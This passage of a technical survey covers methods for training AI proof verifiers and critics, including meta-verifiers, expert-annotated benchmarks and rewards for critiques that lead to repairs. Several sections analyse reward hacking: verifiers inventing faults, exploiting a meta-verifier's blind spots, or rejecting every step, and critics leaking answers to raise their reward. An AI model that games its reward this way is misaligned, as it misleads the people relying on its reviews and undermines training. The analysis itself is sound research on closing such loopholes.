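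Labeling the whole chain avoids having to choose one error, but it requires a rule for steps that inherit a mistake. Hard2Verify counts a step as incorrect if it contains a mistake or derives from one, so steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 would all be incorrect. A reviewer that objected only to steps 1 and 4 would have a precision of 100% but a recall of 50%, despite finding every place where the reasoning goes wrong. It would score lower than a reviewer that also objected to every step derived from those mistakes.

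The strict labels usefully record how far an error's effects spread, but they don't separately mark where each new error begins. With both kinds of label, a program could work out that the error in step 4 affects the answer about the rope, that the error in step 1 doesn't change the answer about the fencing, and that step 3 is sound.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, come close to finding the failing step by rewriting the proof before checking it. A language model divides the proof into small modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument connecting them. A graph records which other modules' conclusions each module uses. The model then checks each module on the assumption that the ones it relies on are correct, so an error inherited from elsewhere does not count against it. A final step filters out complaints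 that are not serious enough to report.

Their example is a solution to a 2024 Olympiad problem. An early result shows that a set cannot contain both a number *d* and its negative. A later lemma uses this result as if it showed that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign. That claim is much stronger, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. In a long proof the two statements may be pages apart, but the rewritten version puts the earlier result next to the argument that misuses it. The reviewer can then object specifically to the inference from one statement to the other, without disputing the earlier result.

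With GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs per proof, the method flagged 28% fewer sound steps on Hard2Verify than direct judging did, and both found about 90% of the incorrect steps. Research papers were much harder. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors later acknowledged an error, and even after eight runs both methods missed roughly 40% of the acknowledged errors.

An error's location conveys little by itself, as the authors' notes on those papers show. In one note, the authors correct a calculation in Lemma 4.1 and add that the main results are unchanged. In another, the authors withdraw the proof of Lemma 5 and say of the main result that "we do not know whether it is true." The benchmark's label for each error is just the lemma number.

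### A verifier that keeps checking after an error

The verifier that Huang and Yang wrote for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad handles the problem of the first error through its instructions, without special training. Its rules for critical errors and justification gaps, described in the previous section, would give a better review of the solution about the field than a request for the first error would. Step 1 is a calculation error, which the prompt classifies as critical, so the verifier would skip step 2. It would still check steps 3 to 5, which do not depend on the error, and should find the false diagonal.

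The prompt's example of a justification gap is a solution that swaps a limit and an integral without showing that this is allowed. The verifier treats the swap as valid and checks the rest of the proof. If the rest is sound, the author knows that only the justification for the swap is missing.

The verifier must quote the phrase or equation where each issue occurs, then explain and classify the issue. It then writes a log of the whole solution, with a short justification for each step it accepts. The prompt forbids the verifier to correct anything. This keeps it from solving the problem itself, but it also means that the report cannot show that a gap is easy to fill.

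If a verifier skips the steps that depend on a critical error, it will miss any second, unrelated fault in those steps. This matters less in Huang and Yang's system because the verifier is part of a loop. A model writes a solution, the verifier lists its issues, an optional stage deletes any issue that turns out not to be real, and the model revises. The verifier then reviews the revised solution and can check the steps it skipped before. The system accepts a solution only if it passes five times. A human author who receives a single report gets no later check of the skipped steps.

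The full system solved five of the six Olympiad problems whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. When each model instead picked the best of its own 32 attempts, scores ranged from 21.4% to 38.1%. The comparison shows that the loop as a whole works, but it does not measure the quality of the objections separately. Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's accuracy. Their impression from long use is that it seldom misses a critical error but sometimes reports gaps that a mathematician would consider trivial.

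### Solving the problem again from the flagged step

All of these tests compare the model's answer with a label. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested predicted error locations without labels, by measuring how the flagged step affected new attempts at the problem. The study used 800 failed answers by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to difficult mathematics problems. A larger model, trained to choose among options, read each answer and estimated the probability that each step was the first error, and the probability that there was no error. The small model then retried each problem four times from just before the step most likely to be the first error and four times from just after it. If the solution went wrong at that step, the attempts that keep it should succeed less often.

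| How the step was chosen | Success rate from just before the step | Success rate from just after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judge | 0.133 | 0.069 |
| Same base model without the special training | 0.106 | 0.061 |
| At random | 0.091 | 0.097 |

Including the step that the trained judge had flagged cut the success rate roughly in half. Including random steps from the failed attempt made no real difference, so the judge was picking out steps that matter. The trained judge's advantage over the untrained one was small. On the 668 answers where both flagged a step, the trained judge's steps lowered the success rate by 0.016 more, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.031.

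The test measures something slightly different from error localization. The wrong perimeter in the example above would have little effect on the result, since a model that continued from there could still get both answers right. That is an advantage for anyone who wants to find the fatal error rather than the first one. But a true step can also lower the success rate, for instance by committing the solver to an approach that leads nowhere. A reviewer that called such a step false would be inventing a fault, and would get credit for it. The result is also an average, and with success rates this low, four attempts on each side provide very little evidence about any single flagged step.

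The judge does not write a reason for the objection, so the reviewer's reason is not checked. Suppose two reviewers flag step 4 of the solution about the field. One says that the square root of 2,500 is 50, not 60. The other says that Pythagoras' theorem does not apply to rectangles. Both would get the same result in the re-solving test and the same exact accuracy, but an author who believed the second reviewer would throw away a correct step and keep the wrong number.

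Asking a model for a written reason does not guarantee that the reason played any part in its verdict. Zhou and colleagues studied the mistakes of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and found that its written checks mostly seemed to justify a verdict it had already reached. When it wrongly accepted a step, it tended to repeat the faulty calculation instead of redoing it. When it wrongly rejected one, it often treated a matter of style as an error of reasoning. The researchers then altered the model's internal state just before it wrote its check of a step, pushing it toward rejection. In one case, the model had accepted the claim that (x − 16 + 100) − 25 equals x + 44. After the change, it calculated the correct result, x + 59, and explained the mistake. The model was evidently able to find the right reason, but whether it did so depended on a leaning toward one verdict that was present before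 it began to write.

The remedy is to score the reason separately. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) does this for answers that cite documents since replaced by newer versions. The judge has to name the document and choose a reason from a short list, and it gets credit only if both are right. A judge that flags the right document for a "content error" has detected a fault without identifying it. A list like this is easy to score and works well when the possible faults are few and known in advance.

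Proofs can fail in many ways, so checking whether a reviewer found a known error requires comparing descriptions of the error. Barkallah and colleagues tested their method on 16 AI-written proofs of research-level results, using 24 errors taken from mathematicians' referee reports. They used GPT-5.5 to compare each prediction with the reports, and counted it only if it matched on both where the error was and what was wrong. In a single run, their method found 66% of the errors with 77% precision, while direct judging found 54% with 76% precision. With only 24 errors in the set, that is a difference of about three errors found.

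## Rewarding correct objections instead of correct verdicts

The simplest way to train a verifier is to reward it whenever its verdict matches an expert's. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with this kind of reward, saw that a verifier could get it while inventing faults, and added a second score for the verifier's reasons. Much of the later work on the problem builds on their method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in November 2025.

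### A reward for the grade alone

Shao and colleagues gathered 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs and had a language model write proofs for them. Mathematicians graded a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or critical gap 0. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning to read a proof, summarize its faults and give it a grade. Its reward was

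R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where s′ is the verifier's grade and s is the expert's. R_format is 1 if the response contains a set phrase and a grade in the right place, and 0 otherwise.

The reward does not depend on the content of the fault summary. The earlier proof that 12 divides n³ − n for every integer n relies on step 3, which falsely claims that two of the three factors are always even. An expert would give the proof 0. If a verifier also gives it 0 but objects only to the factorization in step 1, which is correct, the reward is still 1 × (1 − |0 − 0|) = 1.

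A reward like this treats invented and real faults alike, and inventing a fault takes less work than finding one. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into a crude version of this problem in *ProofVerifier* when they trained verifiers on verdicts alone. Even a model that guesses at random is right about half the time, so training often rewarded reviews that repeated themselves, went in circles or ended in an abrupt, unsupported verdict. Such reviews then became more common, and training often broke down within 5 to 10 updates. The researchers had another model look for these symptoms and withhold the reward when it found them. That model checks only the writing, so a fluent review with an invented fault would still pass.

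Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, directly measured how training on verdicts alone affects the reasons models give. Their models chose the better of two chatbot answers, which is a different task from reviewing. The researchers used GPT-5 to split experts' explanations of their own choices into separate points, then measured how many of those points a model also gave. In one example, two OpenAI models both chose the right advertisement. The larger model, o3, cited the other ad's excessive length and missing product name, while o3-mini cited emojis and layout and gave none of the experts' four points.

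Training a model only on verdicts lowered the share of experts' points that it raised from 25% to 21%. On creative writing, which was not in the training data, the share fell from 24% to 17%. Reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% of all reasons. The model had learned to choose well without the checking that a specific reason requires.

Verdict-only training still makes sense when nobody will read the reasons. Yang and colleagues raised the accuracy of their largest verifier from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 human-labeled proofs. Because the labels were only "correct" or "incorrect", models could supply most of them. People spent less than 100 hours on spot checks, whereas labeling all 20,904 training examples by hand would have taken an estimated 1,200 hours. Labeling reasons takes more work because someone has to write down what is wrong with each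 proof.

### Multiplying in a score for the reasons

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier. Experts first graded a set of the verifier's reviews, and a model learned to predict those grades. Under the rules it follows, a review scores 0 if every fault it lists is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all the faults are real, the review scores 1, unless its wording is inaccurate or its grade does not fit the faults, in which case it scores 0.5. The new reward multiplies this score by the old one:

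R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Here R_score is the term 1 − |s′ − s| from before. The table compares the two rewards for five possible reviews of the proof about 12, assuming the meta-verifier applies its rules correctly.

| Review | Reward for the grade alone | Reward with the meta-verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 0, citing the false step 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Grade 0, citing step 3 and an invented fault in step 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
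| Grade 0, citing only the invented fault | 1 | 0 |
| Grade 0, citing no fault | 1 | 0.5 |
| Grade 1, citing no fault | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row follows from the rule about grades that do not match the faults. A verifier that is sure a proof is wrong but can't find the error does better if it admits this, as a careful reviewer should, than if it makes up an error.

The new reward also has gaps. A verifier that gives the right grade and identifies one real fault already gets the maximum reward, so mentioning a second fault can lower its reward but not raise it. On a proof that deserves 0.5, a verifier that calls the proof perfect gets 0.5, the same as one that gives the right grade but lists one real fault and one invented fault. The rules also require the meta-verifier to ignore anything positive in a review, whether or not it is reasonable. If a review correctly rejects step 3 but wrongly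 calls step 2 sound, the mistake about step 2 does not lower the verifier's reward.

With the new reward, the average quality score of the verifier's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned those scores, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so some of the rise could come from the verifier learning which faults the meta-verifier misses. The score also doesn't measure the share of objections that are real, because a review that gives a proof full marks and lists no faults automatically scores 1. Experts could settle whether the reviews improved by grading new reviews by the versions of the verifier from before and after the change, without knowing which version wrote which.

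There is indirect evidence that the method works. Shao and colleagues used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs and then reviews them. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. In the new reward, the proof's score had a weight of 0.76 and the self-review's score had a weight of 0.24. For a worthless proof, a self-review that identifies the real faults earns 0.24, and one that calls the proof correct earns nothing. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and on problems it failed to solve, it usually identified the real faults in its attempts. These results required good objections somewhere in the process, but they depend on too many other parts of the system to show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

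### Labels without human graders

As the proof-writing model improved, its mistakes became harder for experts to find and label. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labeling:

1. The verifier reviews each proof several times, independently.
2. The meta-verifier checks each review that reports a fault, also several times, and the review counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid reviews agree on the lowest grade that any review gave, the proof receives that grade.
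4. If no review's faults survive checking, the proof receives a 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or are thrown away.

This procedure replaced human labeling completely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no figure.

A hypothetical example shows why the second step is necessary. Suppose each review has a 20% chance of finding the error in a flawed proof and a 10% chance of reporting a nonexistent error in a sound one. Sixteen reviews then have a 97% chance of finding the real error at least once, but without further checking, 81% of sound proofs would be marked as flawed. If five meta-verifiers vote on each complaint, and each is wrong 20% of the time, only about 6% of the false complaints survive and about 9% of sound proofs are marked as flawed. These figures assume that the models make mistakes independently.

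*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tried a simpler method. A model checks a solution 16 times, and the majority decides whether each step is correct. The resulting labels matched the researchers' own on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Voting catches an error only when most reviews identify it, so it would miss the error in the example above, which only one review in five finds. Shao and colleagues' procedure can keep a minority objection if it survives checking.

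Rahman and colleagues also found that giving the checking model the correct final answer produced slightly worse training data than voting did. Knowing the answer biased the model toward approving flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and rejecting sound steps when it was wrong.

### Scoring reviews against experts' notes

A meta-verifier is more reliable when it has an expert's account of what is wrong. For AdvancedMathBench, published in July 2026, Kong and colleagues collected 888 AI-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral problems. They favored proofs for which a model's repeated checks gave different results, so the set is harder than a random sample. Experts recorded the first fatal error in each proof, any recoverable errors before it, and an explanation.

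Models then reviewed the proofs without seeing these notes. One score counted only verdicts. For the other, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, compared each review with the notes and accepted a fault only if the step and the reason both matched. On a flawed proof, a review earned:

- 1 if it found every recorded error and added no significant false complaint;
- 0.75 if it found the fatal error but missed lesser ones or added a few minor false complaints;
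- 0.5 if it rejected the proof but missed the fatal error or buried it among false complaints;
- 0 if it accepted the proof.

The last column of the table is the score with reasons divided by the rejection rate, which gives the average credit a model earned each time it rejected a flawed proof.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) | Score on flawed proofs, counting reasons | Credit per rejection |
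|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 0.92 |

The score of GPT-5.5-xhigh, the OpenAI model at its highest reasoning setting, fell from 73.3 to 55.1 once reasons counted. The second number is an average that includes partial credit, so it is not the percentage of flawed proofs rejected for the right reason. A rejection for a completely wrong reason still earns 0.5. An average of 0.75 per rejection could mean either that the model nearly always found the fatal error but missed something smaller, or that half of its rejections were perfect and the other half missed the main fault. The published averages do not distinguish these cases.

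Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most flawed proofs, but when it objected, its reasons matched the experts' notes unusually well, possibly because it objected only to the most obvious errors. Its combined score on the benchmark was 51.0, well below GPT-5.5-xhigh's 64.9, yet an author who received an objection from each would have more reason to believe Claude's. All of these models now have successors, so the ranking matters less than the finding that a model can miss most flaws and still give reliable objections.

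The experts recorded how serious each error was, but the scoring barely uses this information. A reviewer can earn full credit for finding a fatal error without saying that it is fatal. The benchmark therefore tests two parts of a scoped objection, the target and the fault, and leaves the effect on the conclusion mostly untested.

Misjudged severity shows up most clearly in the valid proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected. Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of these 95 rejections (98.9%) to excessive strictness. The model had treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as real errors. In a typical case, a verifier rejected a sound argument about stability for using a standard approximation without repeating the routine derivation. A complaint like this can be true, since the derivation is missing, but it doesn't justify rejecting the proof.

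The test's format probably contributed. Its instructions tell the reviewer to "judge conservatively" when a step is plausible but lacks support. The answer form has a single list of errors with no place for their severity, and the meta-verifier treats any substantive entry as a rejection. A reviewer therefore had no clear way to note a small omission and still accept the proof.

### Testing the reward in training

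Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier, starting from the open model Intern-S2-Preview-35B. They compared a reward for correct verdicts with one that used the four levels of credit above, then added other changes one at a time. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates before it.

| Version | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
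| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for verdicts | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdicts and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| With extra expert annotation | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| With added valid proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| With eight passes that must all accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

The most important comparison, between the second and third rows, is weak evidence because the test set had only 94 proofs. If about half were flawed, the rise from 67.3% to 72.1% amounts to two or three proofs, and the 95% margin of error on each rate is about 13 percentage points. Testing both versions on the same proofs makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a gain of 2.6 points in F1 could easily be chance. The overall rise in the share of flawed proofs rejected, from 51.6% to 85.0%, is about 16 proofs out of 47, which is too many to attribute to chance.

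The scores in this table also measure only verdicts. They suggest that rewarding reasons doesn't make verdicts worse and may improve them. The reward was meant to improve the trained verifier's reasons, but these scores don't measure whether it did.

Changing the training data had a larger effect than changing the reward. The extra annotated proofs were difficult and mostly flawed, and the verifier trained on them accepted only 56.8% of valid proofs. The researchers then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 that GPT-5.5 or other strong models approved as valid examples. This raised acceptance of valid proofs to 81.4%. AI reviewers may therefore be too strict partly because they are trained on too few sound arguments.

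In the final version, the verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. If the checks were independent, a verifier that accepts valid proofs 81.4% of the time would pass only 0.814⁸, or 19%, of them all eight times. The actual figure is 79.4%. Almost no flawed proofs would pass eight independent checks either, but 15% passed the actual ones. The verifier evidently makes nearly the same mistakes each time, which limits what any scheme based on repeated checks by one model can achieve.

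### Who checks the meta-verifier

Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time, but its task was fairly easy because it had the experts' notes and only had to decide whether a review matched them. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has to determine without notes whether the fault a review describes exists, and a high score at matching reviews to notes is little evidence that a model can do this well.

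Checking a fault should still be easier than finding one. A verifier looking for the error in the proof about 12 has to consider every step and every way it might fail. If the verifier reports that step 3 fails at n = 2, the meta-verifier only has to count the even numbers among 1, 2 and 3. Shao and colleagues add that models need fewer examples to learn to check faults than to find them.

The size of the advantage depends on the objection. "Step 3 lacks rigor" is too vague to test directly, so the meta-verifier has to repeat the search for faults. Checking an objection that a step does not follow may require proving the step or finding a counterexample, which can be as hard as solving the original problem. A meta-verifier that checks only the stated faults also will not detect the ones the review missed.

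Researchers can test a meta-verifier without expert labels by planting errors, because they then know exactly what is wrong in each case. Hu and colleagues, who study explanations of security flaws, inserted known mistakes into records of valid reasoning and measured how many their judge caught. However, planted mistakes may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes naturally, particularly natural mistakes that the judge would also make.

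The shared mistakes are the harder problem, as the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad showed. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's entry, a system that reuses much of DeepSeek's recipe. Its training data included 52,016 examples of meta-verification written by a DeepSeek model. The official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one above the gold medal threshold. Its own verifier and a separate jury of models had both estimated about 32. The whole difference came from problems 3 and 6, where the models gave about four points in total and the official graders gave two. The error is small, but the agreement between the two sets of model graders had made the estimate look better confirmed than it was.

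Adding more checkers, each checking the one before, would not solve this if they all miss the same errors. Developers need some evidence from outside the series, such as experts' regular grades on a sample of the meta-verifier's decisions, including its approvals.

### Other ways to reward reasons

The best controlled test of a reward for reasons comes from outside mathematics. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba trained models to choose between two answers, using the same procedure with two different rewards. The first depended only on whether the choice was right. The second multiplied that reward by a score for how well the model's reasons matched points made by experts. Training with the second reward raised the share of the experts' points that the model gave from 25% to 37%, while training with the first lowered it to 21%. The second reward also led to more accurate choices, with average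 accuracy on two benchmarks of 82.9% instead of 76.8% for a smaller model and 84.6% instead of 80.3% for a larger one.

This test avoids one weakness of DeepSeek's test, because one model scored the reasons during training and a different model measured them afterwards. The improvement carried over only slightly to creative writing, where the share rose from 23.9% to 25.3%. When the researchers rewarded reasons alone, the model began making choices that contradicted its reasons, so they needed to reward the choices as well.

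However, their score for reasons does little to deter invented faults. It gives credit for each of the experts' points that the model matches, and more credit if the matching reasons come early in the model's list. Suppose the experts made two points, and a model lists both first and then adds three invented faults. The precision is 1 at each match, so the score is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, the same as without the invented faults. The experts' lists may also be incomplete, in which case a true reason they left out earns nothing.

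*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) takes a more lenient approach, adding a bonus for good reasons to the reward for a correct verdict. A wrong verdict earns 0, but a right verdict with bad reasons still earns 1, so a reviewer that invents a fault there loses only the bonus. The paper also describes a model that learns from human critiques to score AI critiques where no human one exists.

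Multiplying the two scores, as DeepSeek does, also means that a verifier that gets the verdict wrong learns nothing from the score for its reasons, so a weak verifier receives little guidance on where errors are. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, studied this problem in verifiers that check whether an image fits a description. They trained the verdict and the location of the error as separate tasks, each with its own reward. On a general test of such verifiers, this raised accuracy slightly, from 66.1% to 66.8% for one model and from 67.1% to 68.0% for another.

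One verifier marks an error by drawing a box around it, and a simple formula scores the box by how much it overlaps the correct one. Training with boxes worked as well as training with written explanations scored by another model, and it left no scoring model for the verifier to exploit. But a box, like a step number, shows only where the error is, so the score doesn't reflect whether the verifier's reason for objecting is correct.

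For proofs, *LeanPRM* also trains a verifier without a judge. The proof checker Lean supplies the correct step labels, and the reward gives a weight of 0.7 to the verifier's own step labels and 0.3 to its verdict. For a flawed proof, the step score is the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts times the share of incorrect steps that it rejects, so a verifier that accepts every step gets a step score of zero. After training, a small model labeled every step correctly in 74.7% of test proofs, up from 48.2%. The same model trained on the human labels of PRM800K reached 60.3%.

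However, the labels count every step after the first error as incorrect, which works against narrow objections. In the earlier solution about the field, all five steps would count as incorrect, including the sound step 3. A verifier that rejects all five without reading past the first earns the full reward of 1. One that reads on and accepts step 3 rejects only four of the five and earns 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.86.

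## Rewarding objections that lead to repairs

The rewards in the previous section all require a judgment about the objection itself, which has to come from an expert's notes, a meta-verifier or a set of step labels. Developers can avoid that judgment by rewarding a critique when it helps another model correct the work. Training then runs in a loop:

1. A solver, the model whose work is under review, attempts a problem.
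2. The critic reads the attempt and writes a critique.
3. The solver revises its attempt after reading the critique.
4. A program tests the revision, for example by running the code or comparing the final answer with an answer key.
5. The critic gets a reward if the revision passes.

The basic version trains the critic but not the solver, so the revisions can improve only if the critic's output does. It doesn't require anyone to record where the fault is.

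### Three critics trained on repairs

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the loop to programming in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CTRL, uses the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the solver and trains a second copy as the critic. They first fine-tuned the critic on critiques that the model had written while seeing the test results. During reinforcement learning, the critic wrote eight critiques of each program without seeing any results. A critique earned a reward of 1 if the program revised using it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

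On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, one round of critique and revision with CTRL's critic raised the share of problems solved from 7.9% to 11.8%, compared with 10.7% when GPT-4o was the critic. Part of the gain came from breaking fewer working programs. After fine-tuning alone, the critic's advice led the solver to break about 38% of the programs that already worked, and reinforcement learning cut this to about 11%. But when GPT-4o was the solver on LiveCodeBench, another programming test, CTRL's critiques helped less than those of the untrained Qwen model.

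Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, compared three versions of the reward on grade-school mathematics:

| Attempt → revision | Correct revision | Change in correctness | Bonus for corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding critics for a correct revision, or for the change in correctness, made them too cautious. They protected right answers but seldom got wrong ones fixed. The bonus for corrections made critics too eager to urge changes, because they gained 1 when a wrong answer got fixed and lost only 0.2 when they talked the solver out of a right one. Under each of these rewards, the critic got better at judging one kind of attempt, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

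To fix this, the researchers trained the critic in two stages. In the first, it earns a reward only for the right verdict. In the second, it also earns a reward for a correct revision, while a smaller reward for verdicts and a penalty for drifting from the first-stage model preserve its judgment. Across three test sets, the 7-billion-parameter critic raised the solver's accuracy by an average of 9.0 points over having no critic, and by 3.9 points over a critic that the researchers trained with CTRL's method.

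Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, also combined the two rewards:

R = R_verdict + λ × R_repair

R_verdict is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R_repair is the share of eight revisions that reach the right answer. It counts only when the critic rejected a wrong attempt, so a critic can't earn it by objecting to sound work. The researchers trained with λ = 0 for the first 600 steps, because producing revisions takes a lot of compute, and then with λ = 1 for 300 more.

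The table shows the percentage of problems solved after one round, on one test set from each paper.

| Method and test | No critic | Critic with supervised fine-tuning only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL, 32B, CodeContests | 7.9 | 8.4 | 11.8 |
| Critique-RL, 7B, MATH | 45.7 | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| RefCritic, Qwen 14B, AIME 2025 | 14.4 | 15.0 | 21.2 |

The last column overstates what the repair reward contributed to RefCritic. When Tang and colleagues trained the critic on verdicts alone for the final 300 steps, the solver still reached 19.6% on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. The repair reward added the remaining 1.6 points, and 1.3 and 2.1 points on two other sets. The repair stage raised one score by 1.2 points and slightly lowered the other two for a second critic, built on a stronger reasoning model. Stronger solvers also leave less to repair. The Critique-RL critic improved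 a 72-billion-parameter solver by only 1.2 points on a set of MATH problems.

### Locating errors without step labels

Neither of RefCritic's rewards uses step labels, yet the version built on the reasoning model scored 77.1 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a critic can find the first wrong step. In the same comparison, DeepCritic, which learned from step labels, scored 65.6. This suggests that a critic trained with labels for whole solutions can learn to locate errors.

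However, the reasoning model that reached 77.1 had already scored 68.8 before training, when the researchers simply prompted it to look for errors. Even that score beat DeepCritic, a model half its size. The version built on an ordinary chat model is better evidence for the training, since its score rose from 49.7 to 68.0. But its training began with about 10,000 critiques by a larger reasoning model, and it may have learned some of its skill by imitating them. Tang and colleagues did not run ProcessBench on the critic after fine-tuning alone, or after training on verdicts alone, so it is unknown how much of the 18-point gain came from the repair reward.

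RefCritic's comparison also misnames one of the step-supervised models. It lists an average of 56.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, but *Stop Summation* (2025) reports the same scores for a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tests the actual Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and a 72-billion-parameter version on ProcessBench, and RefCritic's comparison seems to include neither.

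The critics write prose, so to score them, another model read each critique alongside the solution and picked out the step number. This model may sometimes have found the error on its own, though that is less likely because it did not see the problem.

Whole-solution labels can even discourage a critic from locating errors. Tang and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct, but many solutions to hard problems reach the right answer through a false step. A critic that rejects such a solution because of the false step loses the verdict reward. The result therefore supports the modest conclusion that a model can get better at locating errors without step labels in its own training, at least on problems with short final answers. The researchers left proof problems out of the training set.

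### Good revisions after bad objections

The earlier solution about the 30 m by 40 m field shows what the repair reward misses. Step 4 gives the diagonal as 60 m, so the solver wrongly concludes that a 55 m rope is too short. Each of these critiques could lead to a correct revision:

| Critique | How the solver might reach the right answer |
|---|---|
| "Check your work." | It redoes the calculation and gets 50 m. |
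| "The diagonal is 50 m, so the rope is long enough." | It copies the answer. |
| "Pythagoras' theorem does not apply to rectangles. Use coordinates instead." | The distance formula gives 50 m. |
| "Step 4 is wrong because 60² is 3,600, not 2,500." | It corrects the square root. |

All four would earn the same reward, though only the last names the fault and gives a witness for it.

Two of the sample critiques that Xie and colleagues published have this problem. In one, the task was to check whether every odd position in a list holds an odd number. The program instead did an unrelated calculation about subarrays. CTRL's critic wrongly said that the program compared the parity of each number with that of its position. The critic's advice to check the numbers at odd positions directly was sound, though, and a solver that took it would probably have passed the tests.

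The other program counts substrings of zeros and ones that contain at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. Its only real fault is counting a substring twice when both conditions hold. For the string "0" and *k* = 1, it returns 2 instead of 1. The critic mentioned the overlap but also wrongly claimed that the program failed to consider every substring, and recommended replacing the whole method with a slower search. The same tendency appears across CTRL's revisions, which had an average similarity of 0.31 to the original programs, compared with 0.48 for revisions after self-critique. On LiveCodeBench, the share of programs that timed out rose from 10.5% to 16.6%. Some of this may come from the fine-tuning data, for which the researchers recommended asking for a fresh start whenever a program failed every test.

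A critic can also escape a penalty for inventing a fault if the solver ignores it. When the solver's attempt was already correct and stays correct, a critic rewarded for correct revisions still receives the full reward. *ReCrit* (2026) trains solvers to ignore invented faults by distinguishing correct answers they keep after criticism from correct answers they abandon. This makes the solver more reliable, but it would make its revisions a weaker test of the critic.

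Rewarding only objections that lead to repairs can also leave good objections unrewarded. A critic that shows that 12 does not divide n³ − n for every integer n earns nothing, because no revision of the proof can make the claim true. A critic also earns nothing for pointing out the harmless slip in the field's perimeter. Withholding reward for harmless slips discourages nitpicks when only the answer matters, but it suits proofs poorly. A precise objection can also go unrewarded because a weak solver may fail to act on it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) treats this last problem as a reason to train each critic for a particular solver and to keep updating it as the solver improves.

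### Controls for the effect of a critique

The simplest control is a retry in which the solver is told only that its answer is wrong. Suppose a solver gets 50 of 100 problems right, and a reviewer that gives only blanket verdicts accepts 46 of the right answers and rejects 40 of the wrong ones. If the solver retries the 44 rejected problems and succeeds on half, it ends with 46 + 22 = 68 right answers, even though the reviewer never explained what was wrong. The gain would usually be smaller in practice because failures cluster on hard problems.

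None of the three papers reports this control, but each reports something close to it. Xie and colleagues gave the solver the raw test results without a critique, and it scored 9.0% on CodeContests, compared with 11.8% after CTRL's critiques, so the critiques evidently helped by doing more than showing that a program had failed. Tang and colleagues found that fine-tuning made one critic's verdicts more accurate than the solver's own (78.9% against 71.5%), but revisions after its critiques were correct slightly less often (51.4% against 52.1%).

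Xi and colleagues tested whether extra attempts could explain their gains. They trained a solver directly by reinforcement learning and took its most common answer from 12 attempts, which was right 56.8% of the time on MATH. A single attempt, critique and revision with their method reached 58.4%. In another test, they supplied the correct verdicts so the critics differed only in their advice, and their critic still led to better revisions than the others. A version with the correct verdict and no advice would have measured the value of the advice itself.

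Developers need to check separately whether critiques leak answers. CTRL's prompt forbids direct solutions, and RefCritic's forbids the critic to reveal any answer. RefCritic also filtered its fine-tuning data to remove critiques that risked leaking the answer. But neither reward penalizes leaks, so a critic could increase its reward during reinforcement learning by giving the answer away. To test for this, a developer could give the solver the problem and the critique without the original attempt. If the solver succeeds as often as it does with the attempt, the critique probably supplied a solution rather than a correction.

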